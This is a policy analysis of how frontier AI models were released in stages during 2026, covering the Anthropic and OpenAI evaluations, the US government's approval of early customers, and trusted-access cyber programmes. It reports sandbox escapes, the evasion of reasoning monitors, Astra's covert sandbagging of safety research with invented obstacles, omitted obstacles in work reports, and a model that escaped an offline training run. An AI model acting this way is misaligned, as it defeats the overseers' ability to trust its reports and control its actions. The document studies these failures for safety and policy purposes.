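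Mythos is also less exceptional than it was in April. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 known vulnerabilities, version 5.2 found 89.6%, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3%. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) cites a footnote according to which the two models were roughly equal on the company's other cyber tests. But Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the results of version 5.1 in searches for flaws in Firefox.

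### How Anthropic judged the risk of version 5.2

Anthropic concluded that version 5.2 was safe enough to release in this form. The UK's AI Security Institute, the firm Frontier Design and METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, all tested the underlying model first.

For biology, Anthropic had to decide whether the model had reached CB-2, the threshold for helping expert teams create new weapons with catastrophic potential. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the results of an exercise in which participants worked on demanding scientific scenarios for up to 16 hours. In one scenario, involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that the work done with the model would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5.

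The model saved experts a lot of time, but no plan scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. It overestimated how original its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. Anthropic decided that it had not reached the threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what result would have changed the company's mind. MCNAIR independently reviewed the same judgement for Mythos 5.1 and noted that it relied heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Such evaluations are slow, and Anthropic released versions 5.1 and 5.2 only ten weeks apart.

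Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about cyberattacks. It judged that Mythos 5.2 could not run entire operations by itself while inventing new methods of attack and adapting to stay inside a system. But the model did well on the available tests and almost reached the maximum score on one. As with biology, Mowshowitz could not tell where the limit would be next time.

Tests of Mythos 5.2's own behaviour showed a large improvement over earlier versions. Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave it more than 1,800 tasks, most of which it could solve only by escaping. It used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But it suspected that it was in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic acknowledged that the model may therefore behave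 worse in real use than it did in these tests.

The threshold for AI research is a doubling of the pace of progress, and Anthropic stated that its use of the model did not speed up its overall research by that much. Mowshowitz disagreed, citing an estimated speed-up of 1.88 times (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28) and arguing that nobody could confidently rule out a doubling from that estimate. A few days earlier, METR had estimated a similar speed-up inside Anthropic, though for a later internal model.

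The day after the release, Anthropic updated the documents for its planned sale of shares to the public. It told investors it had determined that it met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models and not on what it had observed in current ones. This statement and the one in the system card can both be true, because the policy applies when the company either observes or expects such progress. But the system card alone was more reassuring than what Anthropic told investors.

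## GPT-5.6: a preview whose first users the US government approved

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, the day Anthropic's Mythos 5 returned to selected American organisations, but gave it to only a small group of customers. The company had planned to launch the model openly. In a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Sam Altman called the change "bad news" and wrote that the US government had requested it.

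GPT-5.6 is a family of three models. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Sol as the most capable, Terra as an everyday model at half Sol's price, and Luna as a fast, cheap model. Customers in the preview could use them through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but not through ChatGPT.

OpenAI did not name the customers in its announcement. Tosea, a software vendor, said there were roughly 20, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described them as a small set of US companies. Other outsiders had used the model earlier. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes one tester who had used it for months and another who complained of having lost access.

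Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent officials the names. DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that the government had approved the organisations, which could also get versions with relaxed safeguards. According to Techopedia, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly called Altman to warn against a public release without prior approval. Techopedia also cited an internal memo, first reported by The Information, that described customer-by-customer approval. If these reports are right, officials could keep a customer off the list.

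### Why a model below the threshold got a limited release

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) rates all three models High for cybersecurity risk and for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI had never before given this rating to the smaller models in a family. None reached Critical, the highest level, which in cybersecurity includes the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

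OpenAI tested Sol on Firefox and on Chromium, the open-source browser that Google Chrome is based on. Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not combine them into a complete working attack on its own.

OpenAI gave two reasons for releasing the model in phases anyway. One was that tests can't cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. The system card describes its results as a lower bound, because better prompts, longer runs or different supporting software might reveal greater capabilities. The other reason was that the Critical threshold largely concerns what a model can do without human help, so a model below the threshold could still help a skilled attacker who can assemble an exploit but needs the parts.

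The other reason was that Sol was a large step up in ability. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit development, it was competitive with Mythos Preview while generating about a third as many tokens. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had decided not to offer Mythos Preview to the public.

These reasons are consistent with a rating below Critical, since a developer can always do more than its framework requires. But the government's request, rather than these reasons, explains why OpenAI limited the release on 26 June. The company presumably had much the same results when it was planning an open launch, so it must have considered its safeguards good enough for one.

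In biology, GPT-5.6 passed three of OpenAI's four "indicative thresholds" for High, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached that level.

| Biology test | Best GPT-5.6 score | Indicative threshold | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 55.5% (Sol) | 31% | High |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory protocols | 43.5% (Sol) | 54% | High |
| Questions on hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 84.1% (Terra, counting refusals as correct) | 80% | High |
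| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 48.0% (Sol) | 36.4% | High |
| Predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble | 0.529 (Sol) | 0.600 | Critical |

Deep research had scored 28% on the published protocols in February 2025, so OpenAI's models had improved considerably in 16 months. Sol also missed the indicative thresholds in two tests for Critical, one on designing DNA and one on predicting which proteins bind to each other. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Sol with the biological content filters off. It concluded that the model could give substantial uplift to some people, such as laboratory experts with little computing experience, but had important weaknesses in judgement.

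### What changed in 13 days

OpenAI wanted the preview to show whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether honest customers could still do their work. Classifiers monitor Sol's and Terra's internal activity while the models generate answers. In high-risk cases, the system can pause an answer if a classifier detects a possible violation. A larger reasoning model then checks the conversation to determine whether the answer should be withheld. OpenAI also reviews accounts for patterns that a single conversation would not reveal.

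Before the preview, OpenAI ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks, using computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one Nvidia A100 AI chip.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July. Axios reported Altman as saying that the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, but the article does not list them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published the same day, gives the best indication of what changed. Its summary of the main safety points is almost the same as the preview card's, but adds one point about a more conservative approach to cybersecurity. Sol's cyber safeguards now blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models. Users who were blocked in ChatGPT or Codex could easily retry the request on a less capable model.

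The tenfold figure compares Sol with earlier models, not with the preview, so it is unclear how much stricter the safeguards became in those 13 days. It is also unclear whether officials asked for the change. "Potentially harmful" also covers much legitimate security work. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards would hinder harmless users and promised to reduce the problem as it learned from real use. The capability ratings stayed the same.

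OpenAI could learn something about blocked coding and security work from the about 20 organisations using the API and Codex, but very little about how the public would use ChatGPT. To test Sol on ChatGPT conversations without releasing it, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol rewrite the last answer in each, and counted how often the new answers broke its content rules.

The simulation predicted about as many violations overall as with GPT-5.5, but a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers. When OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5, the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2. That is accurate enough to be useful for ordinary conversations, but old conversations can't show how attackers would adapt to a new model.

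### The executive order of June 2026

The government made its request while it was still designing a process for such releases. President Trump had ordered that process on 2 June in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified way to test AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, in consultation with other officials.

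Only a model's cyber capabilities determine whether the order covers it. A model that was very good at designing viruses but poor at hacking would not be covered, so the biology results above did not affect whether the order applied to GPT-5.6.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to select those partners. The public may have to wait longer than 30 days, because the order sets no limit on how long the partner stage may last. The order also gives officials no role in ending that stage.

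Section 3 of the order ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models.

OpenAI's preview followed part of this plan, since the company and the government both had a say in who got early access. But on 8 July the administration also gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress. The order does not provide for such a decision.

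The framework did not yet exist either. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were still reviewing a draft in late July, according to *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*. The administration finished it in early August but did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Companies can submit closed models, whose weights they keep private, for government review under agreed security terms. The framework does not restrict open models after their release.

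### The case for government involvement

The government's main argument is that a model good at finding and exploiting software flaws could threaten national security by helping foreign intelligence services as much as American defenders. In the dispute over Anthropic's models, officials worried about their use by "military intelligence users in China, Russia, or other countries of concern", as quoted by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. Early access gives selected organisations time to repair their systems first. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

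The government knows things that developers don't. For example, an NSA analyst may know which flaws foreign hackers are already using and so recognise a dangerous capability that a company would consider routine. OpenAI accepts much of this. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in cyber defence and weapons among the resources no private company can replicate.

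This is a strong argument for letting the government test a model before release, but a weaker one for letting officials approve individual customers. Government testers can find a weakness in a safeguard without deciding which companies may buy the product. Officials might know that a customer has poor security or ties to a foreign government, but they could tell the developer and let it decide.

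OpenAI made the same distinction in its objections. Altman called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", but the company wrote in its launch post that "this kind of government access process" should not become the "long-term default", arguing that it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI accepted the limit temporarily because it thought this was the best way to get a broad release within weeks, and it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

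OpenAI also argued that broad access improves security. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at using them in real attacks, so a delay would hurt defenders more than attackers. But attackers also have to find a flaw first, and a skilled attacker may not need help with the rest. The delay also lasted only 13 days, and OpenAI used it to continue testing the safeguards. OpenAI's argument is stronger against a permanent system, in which most defenders would get every new model late.

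Even a permanent system would cover only part of the risk. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, advanced open models from China. Controlling which customers get access also does not prevent harm from models that a company is testing internally, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face, which involved versions of Sol.

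### Does this amount to licensing?

Critics from both left and right have argued that the administration created a licensing system despite the disclaimer in its order. On the day of the preview, the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, published a piece making this case. Its author had predicted when Trump signed the order that the voluntary programme would become involuntary, and saw the action against Anthropic and the limits on GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

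Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the liberal Center for American Progress, made the fullest case in August that the government's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did. He argued that the administration was deciding what standards a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the company could release it to the public. Even if OpenAI agreed voluntarily, it had just seen the government use export controls to force a competitor's models off the market, which Conner considered an implicit threat to every developer.

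Conner also worried about abuse, and gave two hypothetical examples. An administration could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election and refuse it to the other, or it could hold back a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Conner wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict such models, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

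The main counterargument is that OpenAI could legally have refused. The order sets no penalty for developers that stay out of the framework, and the government never formally prohibited the release of GPT-5.6. The disclaimer is also narrower than critics sometimes suggest, because it limits what Section 3 of the order authorises but leaves in place the government's powers under other laws, such as export controls. Using those powers against Anthropic therefore did not strictly contradict the order, though it made the word "voluntary" much less convincing.

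Conner is right about how the process worked for GPT-5.6. If a company asks permission, waits for an answer and has good reason to fear going ahead without one, the effect is much the same as licensing. In some ways the process was worse for OpenAI than a formal licence, which normally comes with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) similarly criticises the order against Anthropic, arguing that the United States has no clear, public process for restricting a private company's model.

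It is harder to say whether one case amounts to a lasting system, because much of the framework is secret. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that were still unknown, including which models the framework covers and who may read it. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

### The September accord

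On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary code. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has adopted for AI.) The other signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control that companies should set up for frontier models:

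- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and oversees the repairs.

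None of these layers determines who gets a model first or when it can go on sale. The accord relies on auditors and company boards, while the GPT-5.6 preview relied on officials. The two approaches are compatible, and the accord did not replace the framework.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. For now, the accord creates no new legal requirements, and a company that ignored it would mainly risk its reputation and its relations with the White House.

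### Staged access in the European code

The European Union also has a voluntary code, but it leaves staged release to the developer. The code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission published in July 2025, lists "staging the access to the model" as one example of a safety measure, along with filtering training data and teaching a model to refuse certain requests. For staged access, it suggests limiting API access to vetted users, widening access gradually based on monitoring after release, or not publishing the model's weights at first. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the code.

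A company that signs the code must assess the most serious risks, decide whether they are acceptable and report its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. The code does not require a staged release, set a minimum length for each stage or give officials a role in choosing customers. OpenAI had judged its safeguards sufficient, so it could probably have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June and still complied.

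The EU's AI Act backs the code with firmer powers, letting the Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Unlike the American process, this one is set out in a public law, and a company can challenge a decision in court. The two systems may also conflict. Conner considers it an open question whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, European regulators may have to rely on a developer's written report until the model goes on sale.

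## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and GPT-6 Astra: verified users get fewer restrictions

OpenAI began vetting security professionals on 5 February 2026 through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, almost five months before it limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Users who show who they are and what they need a model for get fewer refusals when they ask for help with security work.

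OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that safeguards against hacking also hinder the people who protect computer systems, and the programme addresses this problem. To confirm that a flaw is dangerous, a security team often writes a proof of concept, a small program that exploits it. After installing a patch, the team can run the program again to check that the patch works. But the program would also help an attacker get into any computer that doesn't have the patch yet, so a model that refuses to write it hinders both attackers and defenders.

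### Three levels of access to GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out the access tiers as they stood on 7 May.

| Access tier | Restrictions | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Standard safeguards | General use and ordinary programming |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Fewer refusals for verified defenders | Reviewing code, ranking vulnerabilities by urgency, analysing malware, testing patches |
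| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Fewest refusals, but stricter verification and account controls | Authorised penetration tests and other simulated attacks |

The first two tiers use the same model, and OpenAI loosens the classifiers for verified users. GPT-5.5-Cyber is a separately trained variant, but OpenAI trained it mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. The tiers therefore differ much more in what they refuse than in capability, as with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos.

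GPT-5.4-Cyber, the variant OpenAI released in April, could also examine compiled software for flaws and signs of malware without access to the source code, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).

OpenAI's examples show where the lines between the tiers fall. Suppose an engineer wants to check whether a company's website still has a flaw that has already been made public. OpenAI uses a real flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The engineer first asks for a proof of concept with written instructions:

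- Ordinary GPT-5.5 flags the conversation as a possible cybersecurity risk, or declines and offers something safer, such as a scanner that looks for affected versions of the software.
- GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access writes the proof of concept, along with a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on.

The engineer then asks the model to run the test against a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines and offers to help find and update the affected software instead. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepares the live test and tries it on the practice server first. OpenAI showed each request at only two tiers, but presumably ordinary GPT-5.5 would also refuse the live test, and GPT-5.5-Cyber would also write the proof of concept.

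The middle tier lets a user build an attack for a practice machine, while the top tier lets the user try it on a machine that could belong to somebody else. The request in OpenAI's example gave a web address but no proof of permission to test the site, so OpenAI has to rely on what it learned about the user beforehand and what its monitoring detects afterwards.

### How users get in and how they lose access

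Individuals verify their identity and request access, while organisations fill in a longer application. According to OpenAI's help page from the GPT-5.5 period, the company may ask about an organisation's cybersecurity capabilities, the defensive work it plans to do, the account it will use and any information needed to verify it. OpenAI reviews each request and may turn it down. Approval for the middle tier does not include GPT-5.5-Cyber, and customers can't get that model by signing a contract or paying more.

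Members must follow several rules:

- They may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test.
- They may not resell their access, pass it on or build it into a product for customers.
- They should use a separate account for internal security work, so that the relaxed safeguards don't reach other users.
- Since 1 June 2026, individuals using the most permissive models have had to turn on Advanced Account Security, which protects against phishing. Organisations can instead confirm that their own sign-in system does this.

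OpenAI continues to monitor members after admitting them. Its safeguards still block stealing passwords, hiding inside a network, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems. OpenAI also warned in April that it might limit the most permissive models for customers whose data it does not retain, because it would see less of what they were doing.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the fullest description of the penalties, and it covers all accounts, not just members of the programme. If an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI reviews it automatically and sometimes has a person look at it. Repeated attempts to chain exploits together or to search for vulnerabilities on a large scale can count against a user. OpenAI can respond by monitoring the account more closely, making the model refuse more, removing the user's access to advanced cyber capabilities, or suspending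 or banning the user. It may also invite the user to apply for trusted access, which makes sense if the suspicious activity is part of the user's job.

In an April announcement, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to "thousands of verified individual defenders and hundreds of teams", but did not say how many people it had already admitted. The planned programme was far larger than Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations.

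A larger programme has more members who might misuse it. OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, says the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and describes them as an addition to the other safeguards. This is realistic, since an approved company can still have a dishonest employee.

### OpenAI's account of how it differs from Anthropic

Sam Altman had criticised Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview before OpenAI adopted a similar restriction for its own most permissive models. OpenAI says it wants to give access to as many legitimate defenders as possible, using objective criteria and automated checks. A week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The post did not name Anthropic, but the timing made the comparison obvious. Neowin's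 *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* described the two approaches as opposites.

The explanation fits the middle tier. An independent researcher with no well-known employer could apply to OpenAI, but had no obvious way to join Project Glasswing, whose members Anthropic had chosen.

OpenAI's top tier fits less well with its stated aim of not judging who matters most to cyber defence. OpenAI initially gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure. One factor it considers is whether an applicant can "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That is a reasonable way to allocate scarce access, but it requires the judgement OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid.

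OpenAI was already selling ordinary GPT-5.5 to the public, so it only had to decide who should get a more permissive version, whereas Anthropic had to decide who should get its most capable model at all. OpenAI's principle was not really tested until the summer, when the company had a model that worried it more.

### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

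Unlike a High rating, a Critical one requires safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release the model. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them, at every level of severity and without human help.
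- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Standard benchmarks were of limited use in deciding this. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that it had memorized some of the test's software flaws from its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

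OpenAI's experts then gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. They supervised the model but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. They asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started with an ordinary user account on a well-protected operating system and gained full control within 12 hours.

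Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws affecting browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI was probably right to choose the more cautious reading, though it could have argued that Astra was still only High because one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems. A model that can break into two such different targets without guidance can presumably break into others, and rating it too low would have been more dangerous than rating it too high.

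The rating affected OpenAI's own staff before any customers. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules, encrypted saved copies of the model and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions wherever it could use tools. Before employees could use Astra, it also had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model follows its instructions and stays within its limits. OpenAI then gave access to a small group of employees first.

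### Astra for everyone who pays, and its strongest cyber functions for a few

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations in the trusted access programme, by then called Daybreak, got it first. API developers and Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers were due to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI kept the most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

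Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the release to Anthropic's handling of Mythos. The two approaches are similar, but OpenAI was quicker to offer its best model to the public. In that respect, Astra was closer to the pairing of Fable and Mythos in June than to Mythos Preview in April.

In tests reported in the system card, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof of concept with standard safeguards and 92% with the relaxed safeguards of Daybreak Blue, the broader of the programme's two tiers. For simulated attacks, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Astra still completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests, which suggests that Daybreak Blue allows particular kinds of work and leaves most other restrictions in place.

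Much also depends on vetting, because a dishonest member gets the same 92% as an honest one. Once someone is admitted, only monitoring and the threat of losing access limit misuse.

OpenAI had four outside companies look for jailbreaks, and told them more than an ordinary user would know about which safeguard had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company fixed them. Since there were jailbreaks to find, the outside companies' result is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears.

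Vetting users can't prevent the other danger OpenAI identified, which is that Astra might do harm without being asked. A trustworthy hospital could give the model a routine task, and the model might delete records or enter another company's network. So OpenAI extended its internal monitoring system to customers. The system checks the model's reasoning and actions as it works, and can pause or end a conversation if it detects something serious. Users may be able to review what happened and continue in ChatGPT and Codex, but in the API the task stops.

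The system runs alongside the model and does not approve each action in advance, so harm can occur before it intervenes. OpenAI also can't link some API requests into a single conversation, so it can't use the system to pause them.

### Access narrowed as the models improved

When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, most Daybreak Blue members still lacked the advanced Astra cyber functions that the company had planned to give them. OpenAI's later help page describes which users get which functions.

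| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

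Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue but not for Red, which OpenAI reserves for approved businesses, with a few exceptions. Independent researchers can therefore use Astra only with the standard safeguards, under which it almost never writes a proof of concept. They can still get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper and less capable model.

OpenAI's position has changed considerably since April. It has kept its promise of broad access for models at the High level, but it now treats its most capable models much as Anthropic does, admitting organisations after closer vetting. Anthropic has meanwhile moved towards OpenAI's approach by letting security professionals apply for access. Both companies seem to have concluded that identity checks on individuals are enough for moderately dangerous capabilities but not for the most dangerous ones.

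The controls on individual requests have also become stricter. Even after approval, the safeguards relax only once an administrator enables Daybreak for particular employees or projects and, in Codex, the user switches it on. This reduces the harm from a stolen password or a careless colleague, and keeps the normal limits on a model working on something unrelated to security. Organisations using GPT-6 Cyber through the API must also connect from an approved internet address.

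### What surfaced after the release

On launch day, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, it told both models to deliberately do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only the models' reasoning caught nearly every case with Sol, but fewer than 11% with Astra. The result shows that a safeguard OpenAI was relying on for both its staff and its customers is weaker with Astra, though not that Astra would deceive without being told to.

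Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. Such attacks tamper with software that other people install.

OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. It had set up a "honeypot", a tempting but forbidden shortcut, based on the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried the shortcut in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. The results may differ because OpenAI had built its test around a failure it already knew about, while the institute tried something else. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to emphasise that a lack of failures in its tests did not show that Astra was reliable in other settings.

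In November, OpenAI reported that Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so, a problem that its release tests had not caught. According to the company's description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, researchers had noticed the model adding unnecessary steps, giving up on solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had created itself.

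OpenAI gave Astra matching coding tasks, some presented as safety research and others as work to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol had not shown this problem.

The evidence suggests misplaced caution more than a plan to sabotage safety work. The gap grew by 50% when OpenAI told the model to be careful, and the model's reasoning often contained a brief ethical doubt. Marcus Williams, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, thought Astra probably judged the tasks dubious but avoided refusing openly. The Russian business magazine Инк reported that OpenAI found one of its grading tools had favoured hidden refusals over open ones, which may have caused the behaviour.

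If a team asks Astra to look for weaknesses in a new safeguard and the model stops early without saying so, whatever its motive, the team may trust the result and conclude that the safeguard is strong. OpenAI's monitors didn't flag most of these sessions as misbehaviour, and the model's reasoning usually contained no clear decision to underperform. Mowshowitz considered silent sabotage of safety research perhaps the most fundamental kind of misalignment, because a model that did it could pass its faults on to its successors.

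According to Инк, OpenAI's developers received the first complaints in late August, days before the launch. Internal use had therefore revealed the problem in time, but OpenAI needed about two more months to confirm and describe it. A longer limited release to security companies would probably not have helped, because these companies rarely ask a model to do safety research and would have had no matching task for comparison.

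### OpenAI's new reviews

OpenAI changed how it approves models that same autumn, partly because of another escape. On 20 September, a research model in training that was supposed to be offline used a flaw in its network settings to reach a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

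OpenAI described its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. Besides reviewing a model before each stage, it now prepares safety cases and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and tests whether the barriers still hold by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

IT之家 also describes a central control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. The system would have shortened the September incident only if someone had given the order sooner. Most of the delay came after the alert, when people presumably had to work out what was happening and decide what to do.

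The reviews remain internal. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions and that a board committee may oversee them, which leaves the company free to decide how much scrutiny each model gets. It did cancel a release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying in late September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done. Jain described a trade-off in which training a model to keep going when a task gets difficult also makes it more likely to overstep its limits.

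OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November and rated both Critical for cybersecurity. According to the system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of a similar fault. The fault may have been less severe in the new models, but OpenAI has not said what level it would consider unacceptable.

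## Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon: from cyber defenders to top-tier subscribers

Google gave security teams access to each of its two Gemini 4 models 13 days before ordinary paying customers could use it. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 had also lasted 13 days, but OpenAI limited that release at the US government's request. Google presented the staged release as its own approach, although it also took part in the government's voluntary pre-release testing.

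| Date in 2026 | Model | Who gained access |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | Argon | A group of cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program |
| 13 October | Argon | Developers, businesses, scientists and consumers |
| 28 October | Carbon | Some of the programme's cyber defenders, with more partners to follow |
| 10 November | Carbon | AI Ultra subscribers, developers who pay for the API, and Gemini for Business customers |

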